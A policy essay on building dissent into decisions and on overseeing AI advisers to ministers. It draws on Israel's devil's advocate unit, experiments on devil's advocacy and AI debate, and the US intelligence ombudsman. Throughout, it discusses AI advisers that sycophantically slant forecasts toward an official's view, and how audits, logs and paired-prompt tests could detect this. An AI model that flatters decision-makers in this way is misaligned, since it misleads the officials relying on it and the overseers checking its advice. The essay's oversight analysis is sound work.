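In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, Kuperwasser (2007) describes the work of the devil's advocate unit, whose staff regularly criticize the research division's assessments and write papers against them. He ran that division until 2006. The unit's staff also examine sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Their memos go directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers, so the analysts' own chiefs can't block the memos.

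The unit's formal standing is weaker than its access. Its veterans include two reserve colonels thanked in *The Devil's Advocate*, a history of the unit by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), while a brigadier general heads the research division. The book discusses whether the unit should have a basis in law, and acknowledges that many people, including heads of research bodies, doubt its value. It also strongly links the unit's effectiveness to how far the head of Aman trusts its chief, according to a review in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*. A head of Aman who loses that trust can therefore make the unit ineffective without abolishing it. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian employee and a few reservists.

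Analysts outside the unit can write "different opinion" memos that dispute their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser writes that analysts seldom do this, although senior officers do not criticize them for it. He suggests that the official assessment may already include their views. Analysts may also worry about their careers, and Kuperwasser, as a former head of research, might not have heard about that.

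### The warnings of September 2023

The unit's chief argued in September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case at an annual strategy meeting on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before Hamas attacked.

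This account comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December, after the attack, when he had every reason to make his warnings sound as strong as possible. The two notes are better evidence than the two talks, because many people received them and could contradict him. He also did not predict an invasion. Hanauer and Connell cite an Israeli headline that quotes him as having imagined terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts, which are much less serious. His stated reasons were diplomatic: progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority. Meanwhile, sentries were reporting suspicious activity at the Gaza fence, and the two lines of evidence might have been more convincing together.

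Hanauer and Connell conclude that nobody appeared to heed the unit, and doubt that a larger one would have changed that. People who dissented without being assigned to were not heeded either. A sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas was rehearsing a detailed invasion plan, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary". One commander threatened a sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking about such things.

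The army's inquiries support part of this account. In February 2025, they found that estimates had lacked critical internal review, according to the Center for Israel Education (2025), but Zitun reports that they assigned no personal responsibility. A later committee found that army units had collected good intelligence that professional analysis could have turned into an alert (Israel National News' *Terrorists invade Israel on October 7th, 2023*). The committee also faulted Aman for neglecting long-term research into Hamas's growing power, Ynet reports. The army must redo five of its investigations, Bob reports in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations*. When the army disciplined senior officers in November 2025, the government had still not opened a national inquiry, according to DW. These findings do not establish who read the unit's two notes, or whether the readers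 rejected the argument or ignored it because objecting was its author's job.

Other attempts to institutionalize dissent have had mixed results. Efforts to create similar units in Israel's Mossad and Shin Bet were largely unsuccessful, according to INSS. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts that CIA director William Colby proposed a challenge mechanism for US intelligence after the war, but the initiative failed. The Dutch military intelligence service has a devil's advocate. In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, Claver, who holds the post, considers it a success and adds that it now requires enough technical knowledge to review complex, data-driven systems.

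### Experiments on assigned dissent

Laboratory evidence supports assigned dissent more than the Israeli case does. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986), small groups worked on a business strategy problem in one of three ways. Some sought consensus, some had part of the group attack the proposal (devil's advocacy), and some had part of the group develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Both kinds of conflict produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

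Schwenk's meta-analysis of such experiments (1990) compared devil's advocacy with an "expert" approach, in which people receive one recommendation and no critique. Devil's advocacy did better, while the advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear. The expert approach is closer than group consensus to how a minister uses an AI assistant, because she usually consults it alone.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups facing a sincere minority view with groups facing someone assigned to argue it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas, even when the assigned advocate was known to hold the view. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that role-played dissent could lead people to think up further support for what they already believed. People who know that an objection is part of a procedure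 can answer it without seriously considering that they may be wrong.

An AI set always to dissent is an assigned advocate of this kind, so people won't see its dissent as sincere, as they might with a colleague who risks his career by disagreeing. This is a serious disadvantage, but Israel's sentries and sergeant were sincere and their superiors still dismissed their warnings. Sincerity seems to help most when the people in the room are willing to reconsider and have roughly equal rank.

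### Language models as devil's advocates

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave groups an AI recommendation and a language model that raised objections. The model challenged either the recommendation or the group's majority view, and it either joined the discussion or only posted its objection. Challenging the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. The objections usually added little to the workload people perceived, and people rated the versions that joined the discussion as better and more cooperative.

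The choice of which view the dissenting model opposes matters more in a ministry. A sycophantic first assistant recommends what the minister already favours, so an objection to its recommendation is also an objection to her view. But if the first assistant is candid and advises against the blockade she favours, a second model that attacks that recommendation will argue for the blockade. A model set always to dissent should therefore oppose the option the minister favours, whatever the first assistant recommended.

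*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how an AI that offers counterarguments affects groups whose members differ in rank. The researchers put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior, and had every group make decisions with and without the AI. Participants, particularly the juniors, were more satisfied with both the process and the outcome when the AI took part, and workload rose only slightly. Perhaps the seniors minded an objection less when it came from software, and the juniors were relieved that they didn't have to raise it. Twelve groups are too few to settle this, and higher satisfaction does not show that the decisions improved.

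*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested other designs, meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, on 199 participants. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. This fits the evidence that people rated affirming assistants higher than challenging ones and chose them more often. A minister who is allowed to switch off her assistant's objections will probably do so, and an agency that surveys its staff about the assistant may switch them off for her.

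### Whether constant dissent carries information

The main argument against setting an AI always to dissent is that the minister learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that the blockade plan is sound. The AI would object whether the plan was sound or flawed, so by Bayes' rule she should remain 70 per cent confident. She would learn more from the mere fact of an objection if it came from a colleague who objects only when worried.

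The usual reply is that dissent is valuable for the debate it causes. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza make a version of this argument about the Israeli unit, saying its success depends less on whether its assessments prove right than on whether it creates competition between interpretations, which forces analysts to expose the assumptions behind their own assessments.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence for the reply. In its experiments, two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. One model always defended the wrong answer, so the judge could learn nothing from their disagreement alone. Human judges still chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. However, the judges could see which quotations from the text were genuine,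 and there is no similar way to check a prediction about whether an adversary will back down.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested AI debate on people who already held opinions about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 per cent compared with hearing a single AI adviser. It helped less when people's starting beliefs ran against the evidence, as a mistaken minister's would.

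Suppose 70 of 100 plans are sound, and an AI set always to dissent finds a serious objection to 20 per cent of the sound plans and 60 per cent of the flawed ones. It offers only weak objections to the rest.

| What the mode produces | Sound plans | Flawed plans | Chance that the plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious objection | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| Only weak objections | 56 | 12 | 82% |

Constant dissent is now informative. If a determined critic with access to the evidence finds only a quibble, the minister has good reason to be more confident in the plan. If she drops every plan that meets a serious objection, she avoids 18 flawed plans and loses 14 sound ones. That is a good exchange only if a failed blockade does much more harm than a missed opportunity.

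All of this depends on whether she can tell a serious objection from a weak one. If she judges correctly only 75 per cent of the time, a plan whose objection looks serious to her still has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and one whose objection looks weak has a 77 per cent chance. If she approves any plan with a better than 50 per cent chance of being sound, she approves them all, and the mode changes none of her decisions. A language model makes this worse because it can write a fluent, confident case for almost anything. If all its objections look equally good to her, her estimate that a plan is sound returns to 70 per cent.

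So the reply to the objection works only if someone checks the arguments. For example, an aide can find out in an hour whether the adversary has enough transport aircraft to resupply the island. The mode should also report a separate forecast that isn't slanted toward dissent, so that the minister gets an estimate that can agree with her as well as the objection.

### Kwik's proposals for militaries

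Kwik says sycophantic military AI worsens commanders' existing biases in the short term and leads the organisation to trust its systems too much in the long term. His research institute gives the example of an officer who reads in a model's output that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing (Asser Institute's *[New publication] "Digital yes-men*).

He first proposes that developers train the model on conversations in which people challenge wrong assumptions instead of confirming them, and penalize inaccurate answers that conform to the user's view. Second, commanders would learn about the risk and practise avoiding wording that tends to produce agreement. Finally, he proposes tools and procedures to limit the damage when a sycophantic answer still reaches a user.

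Kwik argues that design alone is not enough because developers can never completely remove sycophancy at that stage. The Asser Institute blames both ratings and the mostly affirming human language that models learn from. A penalty for sycophancy also works only where the trainer knows the right answer, as in an exercise but not in a forecast about the minister's adversary.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests provide good support for user training, because questions drew much less sycophancy than confident statements. But a minister under pressure will forget to phrase things neutrally, and her assistant may have stored speeches that reveal her views. Procedures are therefore worth having even if the first two remedies work fairly well. One would be a fixed dissent mode, which requires neither a perfect model nor a careful user.

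### Design choices for a fixed dissent mode

If a devil's advocate objects only when asked, the objection may come too late. Hanauer and Connell report that the first known request from a senior official for an alternative analysis on Gaza came in the early hours of 7 October 2023. The chief of staff's office had woken him at 3.30 a.m., and he told Aman to review its information sceptically. Hamas attacked about three hours later.

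Showing an objection every time adds to the reading. If the minister's office asks the assistant 40 questions a week and each objection takes three minutes to read, the objections take two hours a week. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (Srivatsan, 2026), an opinion article by a retired Indian naval officer, claims that AI suggested about 42 targets an hour to US commanders in the 2026 war with Iran. If that figure is even roughly right, there was only about a minute and a half to consider each target, including any objection to it.

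Agencies could limit the dissent mode to high-stakes questions, but a trigger based on leaders' priorities could leave out important threats. In 2023 Israel's leaders ranked Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank above Gaza, so such a trigger would have left out the question of an attack from Gaza. A better trigger would be how much damage a wrong assessment would do, however unlikely the error seems. Software can also easily write an objection for every question and store them all, while showing staff only those on high-stakes questions and a random tenth of the rest. The random sample would give staff a chance to notice if the trigger was too narrow.

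The next choice is between a single objection and a full rival assessment. A single objection, such as "the adversary can resupply by air", is quick to read and check. A rival assessment might say that the adversary intends to hold out until winter, and list what the minister should expect to see if that is true: more transport flights, food rationing, reservists called up. It takes longer to read but gives her something to check after the blockade begins. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's results, rival assessments were better at exposing assumptions. It would be sensible to use a single objection for routine questions and a rival assessment before any use of force.

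Either version needs a clear claim to argue against. According to the history of the Israeli unit, analysts often write assessments that are too vague to challenge or that mix several arguments together. The first assistant should therefore have to give a probability and its two or three main reasons before the dissent begins.

The minister's staff should not control whether the dissent mode is on or how it is set up, because an aide could undermine it by limiting objections to ten words, assigning it a weak model or leaving a report out of its folder. The mode needs a separate model, instructions that the office can't edit, and access to more documents than the minister's own assistant has. It also needs protection from neglect, since the Israeli unit kept its mandate while losing most of its staff. Even with full access, the mode can't use reports that nobody has written, and after 2021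 only three people in Israel's Gaza Division were analysing Hamas's ground forces.

It also matters where dissent appears in a briefing. Srivatsan argues that AI systems generate unlikely, dangerous scenarios, but that software built to save commanders' time assigns them low confidence and puts them in annexes. He offers little direct evidence of how the systems in the Iran war worked, though his concern is reasonable for any briefing that someone has to shorten. He proposes that a "Red Cell Officer", with authority to bypass the chain of command, certify that the commander explicitly considered the dissent. Officers can sign certificates without reading anything, so a written answer to the objection, even one sentence long, would be better. Staff could then question that answer, for example by asking a minister who wrote "we will close the airfield" how she would do it.

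He also proposes running independent AI systems that start from different assumptions, so that any agreement between them doesn't just reflect shared assumptions. When the systems disagree, a person would have to intervene.

An agency can test the mode before relying on it. Suppose the agency takes 100 old plans that experts consider sound, plants one serious flaw in half of them and runs the mode on all 100. If the mode finds 30 of the 50 flaws and raises a serious false alarm about 10 of the 50 untouched plans, it has the 60 and 20 per cent rates used in the table. If it raises serious objections to both groups equally often, its objections don't help the agency tell flawed plans from sound ones. The agency should repeat the test after every update, because an update could make the model sycophantic, so that it still objects but in ways that are easy to dismiss.

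The last choice is whether to log the objections. A log would let the agency compare them with later events and see whether assessments ever change in response, the standard the Israeli unit's historians prefer. It would also prevent an argument like the one over September 2023, where the public evidence is a letter the unit's chief wrote after the attack. But a minister who knows that every objection is on record may stop asking the assistant about anything risky, or ask on her own phone. Sealing the log for a fixed period would reduce that temptation. Someone outside her office, perhaps an ombudsman, should keep the log so that nobody who ignored a warning can delete it.

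## The US intelligence ombudsman as a precedent for oversight of AI advisers

The US intelligence ombudsman hears complaints that human analysts' assessments have been politicized, meaning slanted to suit the policy or interests of those who receive them. A sycophantic AI adviser slants its advice to suit a minister in much the same way, so the ombudsman's record gives some idea of what an overseer of AI advisers could achieve.

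### What Congress required after Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The invasion followed five months later, and inspectors found no stockpiles. Barry Zulauf, the intelligence ombudsman from 2018 to 2021, traces the creation of the office to that failure and to the failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021) writes that in both cases the agencies relied on poor intelligence, did not challenge their assumptions, and absorbed the prevailing view of the threat.

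Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies. The director must make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis, also known as red-team analysis, where appropriate. The director must also make someone responsible for ensuring that finished reports are objective and independent of political considerations. That person may not help produce the reports and must survey intelligence staff about objectivity every year. The director must also appoint an ombudsman to hear analysts' complaints of politicization. The ombudsman can offer advice, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. The section that creates the post does not let the ombudsman block a report or overrule a manager, and it does not protect the ombudsman from dismissal.

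The director's office, ODNI, set out the detailed rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must not let policy preferences influence their judgements. They must state their main assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, explain any change from earlier assessments, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. They also shouldn't avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

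The directive gives words of probability fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, and "likely" or "probably" means 55 to 80 per cent. Under this scale, an AI adviser could not tell the minister that the adversary will "probably" withdraw when the chance is 40 per cent. But the scale would miss flattery that stays within a single range. If the evidence supports 58 per cent and the adviser raises the figure to 75, "likely" is still the correct word, so an overseer needs to see the number to detect the change.

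The directive covers the intelligence agencies' analytic products, so an analyst who drafts a report with AI still has to meet its standards. If a minister asks a chatbot directly, the answer probably isn't an analytic product in this sense, and the ombudsman might have no authority over it.

### The report on the 2020 election

In 2020, analysts complained that their superiors were distorting assessments of Russian and Chinese efforts to influence the US presidential election. They had gone to their own managers first, but almost all the analysts told Zulauf that this had not resolved the problem. Ombudsmen at three agencies then brought the complaints to him, and in October the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a review. Zulauf and his deputy interviewed analysts and senior leaders, read emails, and compared officials' public statements with what the agencies had agreed.

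Zulauf's report of 6 January 2021 described political pressure on the Russia assessments. Acting director Richard Grenell held up one memo for weeks, and some of the editing it went through appeared to be politically motivated. An earlier edit had moved the gaps in the intelligence to the top, above what the agencies knew about the threat. The manager who made that edit defended it as good practice because readers should know what analysts don't know. The talking points officials wrote for a March briefing also misrepresented the agencies' views, and Zulauf could not find anyone who admitted writing them.

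The report also found politicization from below. Some China analysts were reluctant to bring their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies and didn't want to support them. When two senior analysts wrote a memo giving an alternative view of China's activities, CIA managers pressed colleagues to withdraw their support for it. Some of those colleagues were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return there.

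Zulauf asked a separate team to check the published assessments against the analytic standards, and the team found no sign of politicization. The evidence of it was in the drafts, emails and interviews. Similarly, someone who read only a minister's finished briefing from an AI adviser would not see that an aide had told the AI to leave out the odds of failure.

ODNI's leaders believed they were looking for a way to deliver intelligence that the Trump administration would accept, and no official there described the edits in openly political terms. A supplier could likewise soften an AI adviser's answers so that a government would accept them, without anyone ordering it to.

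Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket when he told Grenell's successor, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law. Ratcliffe released the report unchanged and accepted its recommendations. The next director, Avril Haines, also accepted the findings, and her office added lessons on politicization to new analysts' training. In March 2021 she declassified the agencies' election assessment, ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021). It included the dissent of the national intelligence officer for cyber, who believed that China had taken some steps to undermine Trump's re-election.

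Both political camps found something to use in Zulauf's report. The Washington Examiner's headline was *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*, while the New York Times headline blamed the Trump administration. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Ratcliffe cited the ombudsman's research to argue that the officer for cyber was not alone in his view. An overseer who finds fault with only one side would be easier to dismiss as partisan.

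The report came ten months after the March talking points and two months after the election, too late to correct what officials had told the public before the vote. Zulauf also did not interview Grenell or any of his staff who had left ODNI, because the ombudsman had no authority over them. An aide who reconfigures a minister's AI assistant and then changes jobs could avoid questioning in the same way.

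### The removals of 2025

The ombudsman succeeded in 2021 partly because the director neither dismissed him nor edited his report. In 2025, another director removed the leaders of a body whose conclusion had embarrassed the president.

In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments that draw on all the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government did not control the gang Tren de Aragua. This contradicted a claim Trump had made when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport alleged gang members. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes emails in which Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence (DNI), asked for "some rewriting" and more analytic work "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". Julia Curlee, a former intelligence officer, writes in Lawfare that the Council's acting chair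 held firm.

In May, weeks after the Council published the assessment, Gabbard removed its acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof (The Week, *Gabbard fires intelligence chiefs after Venezuela report*). The administration said she did so to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025). Gabbard also moved the Council from the CIA to her own headquarters. Her spokesperson gave the same reason for the move, but critics thought she intended to impose the policy line on analysts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence Community's Politicization*.

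The administration's argument deserves some weight. The 2004 Act makes the director responsible for objective analysis, and Zulauf had found analysts who let their opinions of policy affect their work. A director who suspects this can't simply defer to the analysts. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request* notes that a new assessment can be requested for legitimate reasons as well as political ones. New intelligence would be a legitimate reason. Kent's concern about how others might use the document was political. That concern and the timing support the critics, but they don't prove why Gabbard removed the two officials.

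Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* points out that the administration removed senior staff and tightened ODNI's control without changing any related law. The analytic standards and the ombudsman's post therefore stayed in place. The ombudsman may inquire into a removal that looks like politicization, but the Act gives him no power to reverse it. An overseer of AI advisers with the same powers could identify the sentence an aide had added but could not have it deleted.

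The removals may also have affected analysts who kept their jobs. In July 2026, Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* reported a survey in which CIA analysts worried that political influence was compromising their objectivity. Zulauf wrote in 2021 that surveys and evaluations showed politicization was rare. The surveys may have asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

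### What an overseer of AI advisers would need

The 2020 inquiry began because analysts noticed what their superiors had done to their work. When an AI adviser writes a briefing, there is often no analyst to notice. If an aide instructs the AI to leave out the odds of failure, no analyst's work has been cut, so nobody feels wronged or complains. An overseer would have to look for faults without waiting for a complaint.

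The overseer would first need the live system prompt and its change history, including who made each edit. This would have shown within minutes who wrote something like the March 2020 talking points. Occasional inspections of the current prompt would not be enough. If the overseer read the prompts of a random 10 per cent of offices each quarter, a harmful instruction that stayed in place for four inspections would have only a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, chance of discovery. An aide who heard of an inspection could also delete the instruction the day before and restore it the day after, but the history would show both edits. The history should also cover the assistant's stored documents and memory.

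With logs of questions and answers, the overseer could assess how much harm an instruction had done. If it was in place for three weeks, the overseer could find out whether it affected two answers about office furniture or a forecast that the cabinet used to approve the blockade. The log should also record which documents the model received with each question, so that when an answer ignores air resupply, the overseer can tell whether the model left out what the report said or never received the report.

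Third, an overseer needs the right to run paired-prompt tests, which change only the official's stated view, on the version of the assistant the office uses. These tests could make oversight of AI better than oversight of people. An overseer can remove the aide's sentence and test the assistant again, whereas Zulauf could not test what would have happened in the spring of 2020 without Grenell. This works only if the agency or supplier has kept a copy of the model the minister consulted in March, since the current version may answer differently.

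The overseer's findings must also reach someone outside the office that uses the AI adviser. Zulauf's inquiry led him to the officials he worked for. Since a 2022 amendment to Directive 203, the ombudsman has held no other post in ODNI and has operated independently, but still reports to one of the director's deputies. An overseer of AI advisers should send each report to the agency and a legislative committee at the same time. If a minister's chief of staff receives it first, he can delay it, as Grenell delayed the memo.

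Finally, the overseer needs protected tenure, such as a fixed term and removal only for a stated cause. Zulauf's signed resignation letter shows courage, but oversight shouldn't depend on having an unusually brave person in the post. Junior staff need protection too. Directive 203 requires the ombudsman to keep complaints confidential, except in cases of serious misconduct or violations of law. It also lets analysts from other agencies bypass their own agency's procedures if they believe these won't protect their identity. A technician who sees an aide tell the minister's AI assistant to leave out casualty estimates would need a similar way to complain.

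### Who could do the job

No existing US body clearly has all of this. The most plausible candidates have different strengths:

| Candidate | Access to the assistant | Independence from the official | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's inspector general | Broad legal right to the agency's records | Reports to Congress as well as the agency head, but the president can remove them | May lack people who can test models |
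| Congressional committee | Can demand records by subpoena | Outside the executive branch, but members have party interests | Depends on others to hand over evidence |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests commercial models by agreement with developers | Part of the Commerce Department | Can't compel an office to reveal its settings |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Outside government, but may want more work from the agency | Can lose access after an unwelcome report |

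Access and independence are worth little without each other. Suppose an internal overseer can find 90 of 100 harmful instructions but reports only 30 of them for fear of dismissal. An outsider who can find only 40 but reports them all would expose more harmful instructions.

Among existing watchdogs, inspectors general have the access closest to what an overseer of AI advisers would need. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving it. The notice requirement is therefore weak protection for someone investigating a president's own adviser.

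Congress is better protected because a president can't dismiss a committee, but it can lose access to information. Lawmakers briefly stopped receiving reports from Gabbard's office after the US intervention in Iran in June 2025 and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, according to two people quoted in a news article excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026). Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

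Dividing the work among several institutions would probably be better than giving it all to one. An inspector general could obtain the prompts and logs, the Center or a cleared outside evaluator could run the tests, and a committee could receive the results automatically. An official who wanted to suppress a bad result would then have to pressure several institutions, at least one of which would not work for her.

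### White House control over tests and records

Two recent presidential directives would make that arrangement harder in national security. Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires AI in this field to be steerable. It also told the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to write standard test methods. They had until 3 October to submit these to the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review them before publication, "where appropriate".

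There are good reasons for a review. An adversary could learn how to attack a system from a published test, and central coordination could stop each agency from inventing its own standard. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the memorandum brings testing in-house and leaves accountability with agency leaders and commanders. This is reasonable for most faults, since a commander wants to know if a system crashes or leaks secrets. But the people accountable for a sycophantic system may like being agreed with. White House staff could approve thorough tests of security and reliability that never vary the user's opinion. The results would be honest but wouldn't show whether the adviser flatters the president. An independent overseer should therefore be free to add tests to the standard set.

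The second directive, Executive Order 14438, concerns evidence that suppliers hold, such as system prompts, model versions and logs. Trump signed it on 20 November 2026. It requires federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency of congressional requests about their government work, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that the executive branch considers privileged. A company that doesn't comply could lose its contract or become ineligible for new ones, as the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) explains.

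The duty to notify applies whether or not the request seeks privileged material, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). If a committee asked a supplier why an assistant used by the minister's American counterpart had come to favour the blockade, the counterpart's office could learn of the request before the committee saw any documents, and an aide would have time to rewrite the prompt. Suppliers or agencies should therefore save dated copies of the prompt automatically, so that nobody warned of a request can change the record.

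According to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), the administration's reasons are that officials need to discuss sensitive matters with contractors without fearing disclosure, and that a company might hand over privileged information before the executive branch can object. That concern is stronger for AI suppliers than for most contractors, because an AI supplier may hold a record of an official's unfinished thoughts, not just the kind of correspondence a shipbuilder has with the navy.

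Critics see the order as an attempt to obstruct Congress just before Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called it "blatantly unlawful". Its practical effect is uncertain. Moore & Van Allen note that agencies must take further steps before it binds contractors, and that it sets no deadline for the budget office's guidance. According to Arnold & Porter, Congress can still issue subpoenas and hold a company in contempt even if the company has been instructed to withhold documents. Suppliers could face penalties whether they obey the administration or Congress.

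### The case against oversight

Executive privilege is useful because leaders get better advice if they can discuss bad ideas in private. The Supreme Court has recognized a qualified privilege against disclosure to Congress. A minister might ask her assistant to make the best case for bombing the adversary's port because she wants to understand why her generals favour it. She may stop asking such questions if she expects them to be read aloud at a hearing, where they would look like plans.

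Much of the oversight can be done without reading the minister's conversations. Paired-prompt tests use invented scenarios, and the system prompt shows how her office set up the assistant, not what she asked it. An overseer could have routine access to both, and open the conversation logs only when a test or complaint gave a specific reason to. The prompt may still contain sensitive material, such as her negotiating limits. But if her office could black out whatever it considered sensitive, it could also black out the sentence that caused the problem, so a cleared overseer should read the whole prompt and publish only a summary.

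Secrecy is a harder objection, because a complete log of a leader's questions would be among the most valuable things a foreign spy could steal, and each additional reader adds to the risk. Zulauf's inquiry offers a partial answer. He dealt with classified election intelligence, published his findings in an unclassified report, and offered to give the committee the classified details on request. An AI overseer could likewise report that an instruction raised forecasts of success by 15 points without naming the operation. Because the logs could still be stolen, agencies should delete them after a fixed period unless an inquiry is open.

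Oversight could also slow a government down. If an overseer had to approve each change to an assistant, an aide couldn't adapt it quickly during a crisis. Review after the fact avoids this, but it can come late, as the election report shows. Because the assistant is software, a change could take effect immediately while the agency reruns the paired-prompt test. If the assistant fails the test, the agency would restore the previous instructions the same day and tell the minister which answers to check.

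The most practical objection to oversight is that leaders will move to tools nobody monitors. Suppose the minister's official assistant skews 15 of every 100 forecasts towards her view, oversight would reduce this to 5, and the app on her phone skews 20. If she moves a share *m* of her questions to the app, the number of skewed forecasts per 100 is 5(1 − *m*) + 20*m*, which reaches 15 when *m* is two-thirds. Below that share, oversight still reduces the number of skewed forecasts. If the app skews 50 forecasts in 100, the break-even share falls to 22 per cent.

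Those averages understate the problem, because the minister will move the questions she least wants on record to a private tool, perhaps starting with the blockade. She would also be typing secrets into a consumer product. A ban on private tools would be hard to enforce against a minister, and harder against a president. It would be easier to regulate what enters the formal decision. The cabinet office could refuse to circulate an AI forecast unless the monitored assistant had also answered the question, without being told which option the minister prefers. She could still consult her phone, but her colleagues would see an answer she had not chosen.
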